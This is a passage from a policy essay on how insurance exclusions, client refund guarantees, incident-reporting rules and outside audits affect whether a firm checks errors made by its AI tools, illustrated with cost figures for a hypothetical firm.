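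A blanket insurance exclusion is expensive for a careful firm and doesn't reward good checks. It can apply to a contractor who used AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job, whether or not anyone checked that estimate. Without insurance, a single missed $2 million error could bankrupt the invented firm even if it reviews every document.

Replacement cover still has gaps. Trades Coverage found no standalone policy from state-licensed insurers that would restore the missing cover for contractors. Testudo promised a policy without "invasive, time-consuming audits", which would spare careful firms some expense but give the insurer less information to identify and reward them. By contrast, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), a start-up called Harbor has raised $10 million and wants to monitor every AI agent a client runs, block bad decisions and insure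 the remaining risk.

Analysts cited by Big “I” expect some future insurance exclusions for AI to make an exception for use that is disclosed and auditable. That would give a firm that checks nothing a reason to keep records, but not necessarily to read them. A better condition for coverage would be that the firm measure its AI's error rate or the share of errors its checks catch.

Insurers also have to set a price, and Lyons explains that they have little history of AI losses to base it on, and that one badly adjusted AI inspection system could pass a whole batch of faulty products and cause thousands of identical claims. An insurer can usually spread the risk of unrelated errors across many clients, but this is much harder if a model they all use fails for all of them at once.

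### Clients' contract terms

A client can make its supplier bear more of the loss without waiting for a new law. If the invented firm's clients insist on an extra $200 refund for every error they find, and they find half of them, each error costs the firm $200 on average instead of $100. Selective review then becomes the cheapest process.

A refund guarantee also helps careful firms stand out. It would cost the firm $20,000 a month if it checked nothing, but $8,800 if it reviewed its riskiest documents, so a careful firm can offer the guarantee at a lower price. This partly solves the problem of buyers who can't tell checked work from unchecked work, because a firm's refusal to offer the guarantee suggests that its error rate is high.

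The guarantee works poorly if clients can't find the errors. They could instead ask for the firm's review rate, the results of its random samples, or the right to have an outsider check some documents. A firm with good records can provide these easily, although answering a different questionnaire from each of fifty clients could take up much of an employee's time. Standard terms across an industry would reduce that work.

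Large buyers, such as the government of Newfoundland and Labrador, are in the best position to insist on such terms. A customer who clicks "accept" on a website can't negotiate, and people who never signed a contract, such as patients affected by a faulty staffing plan, can't use one to protect themselves.

### Compulsory incident reports

A badly designed reporting rule would punish firms for finding errors. Suppose clients notice one in ten of the errors that reach them. If the invented firm checks nothing, it learns of 20 errors a month. If it reviews selectively, it catches 112 itself and hears about another nine from clients. If the law required a report for every known error, at $200 of staff time each, the firm would spend $24,200 a month on reports if it reviewed selectively and $4,000 if it checked nothing.

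Limiting the rule to errors that reached someone outside the firm would reverse this. The careful firm would then spend $1,800 and the careless one still $4,000. Limiting it further to serious errors would cut the cost for both. But a firm that checks nothing could still comply without knowing about 180 of its 200 errors, so having to report errors wouldn't by itself make it look for them.

Reports may mainly benefit people outside the firms that file them. Catalini and colleagues argue that standardised incident reports would make AI risks easier to insure. The reports would also supply some of the loss history that Lyons finds lacking, and clients could learn which kinds of work go wrong. But firms would have to report how much work their AI did as well as how many errors they found. Otherwise the reports, like the database of court cases, couldn't provide an error rate.

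### Compulsory audits

An outside audit is harder for a firm that checks nothing to ignore, because it doesn't depend on clients noticing errors. The auditor still has to measure the right thing, since an error count from a random sample may not show whether the firm checks its work. In a random sample of 300 documents, an auditor who found every error would expect about six if the firm checked nothing and between two and three if it used selective review, a difference that could easily be chance.

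An auditor could distinguish the two firms much more clearly by planting errors. If the auditor added 50 errors that resembled the AI's real ones, the firm with selective review would catch about 28 and the firm without review would catch none. Reading a firm's written procedures would be cheaper but much less informative, because a one-second review can satisfy a policy that requires review.

The careful firm would pay for the audit even though it already does much of this work itself. If the audit took 150 hours a year at $100 an hour, it would cost $15,000, or $1,250 a month. That is about what the invented firm spends on its own random sample, and the audit could replace part of that sample. For a consultancy that writes 40 reports a year, the same audit would add $375 to the cost of each report. A rule could exempt small firms whose errors do little harm, or require them to have an audit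 only every few years.

The audit result also has to reach someone who can act on it, such as a client, an insurer or a regulator. If only the audited firm sees it and still bears a quarter of each loss, the firm learns its error rate but remains $800 a month better off without selective review. If the firm chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, so someone else should appoint the auditor.
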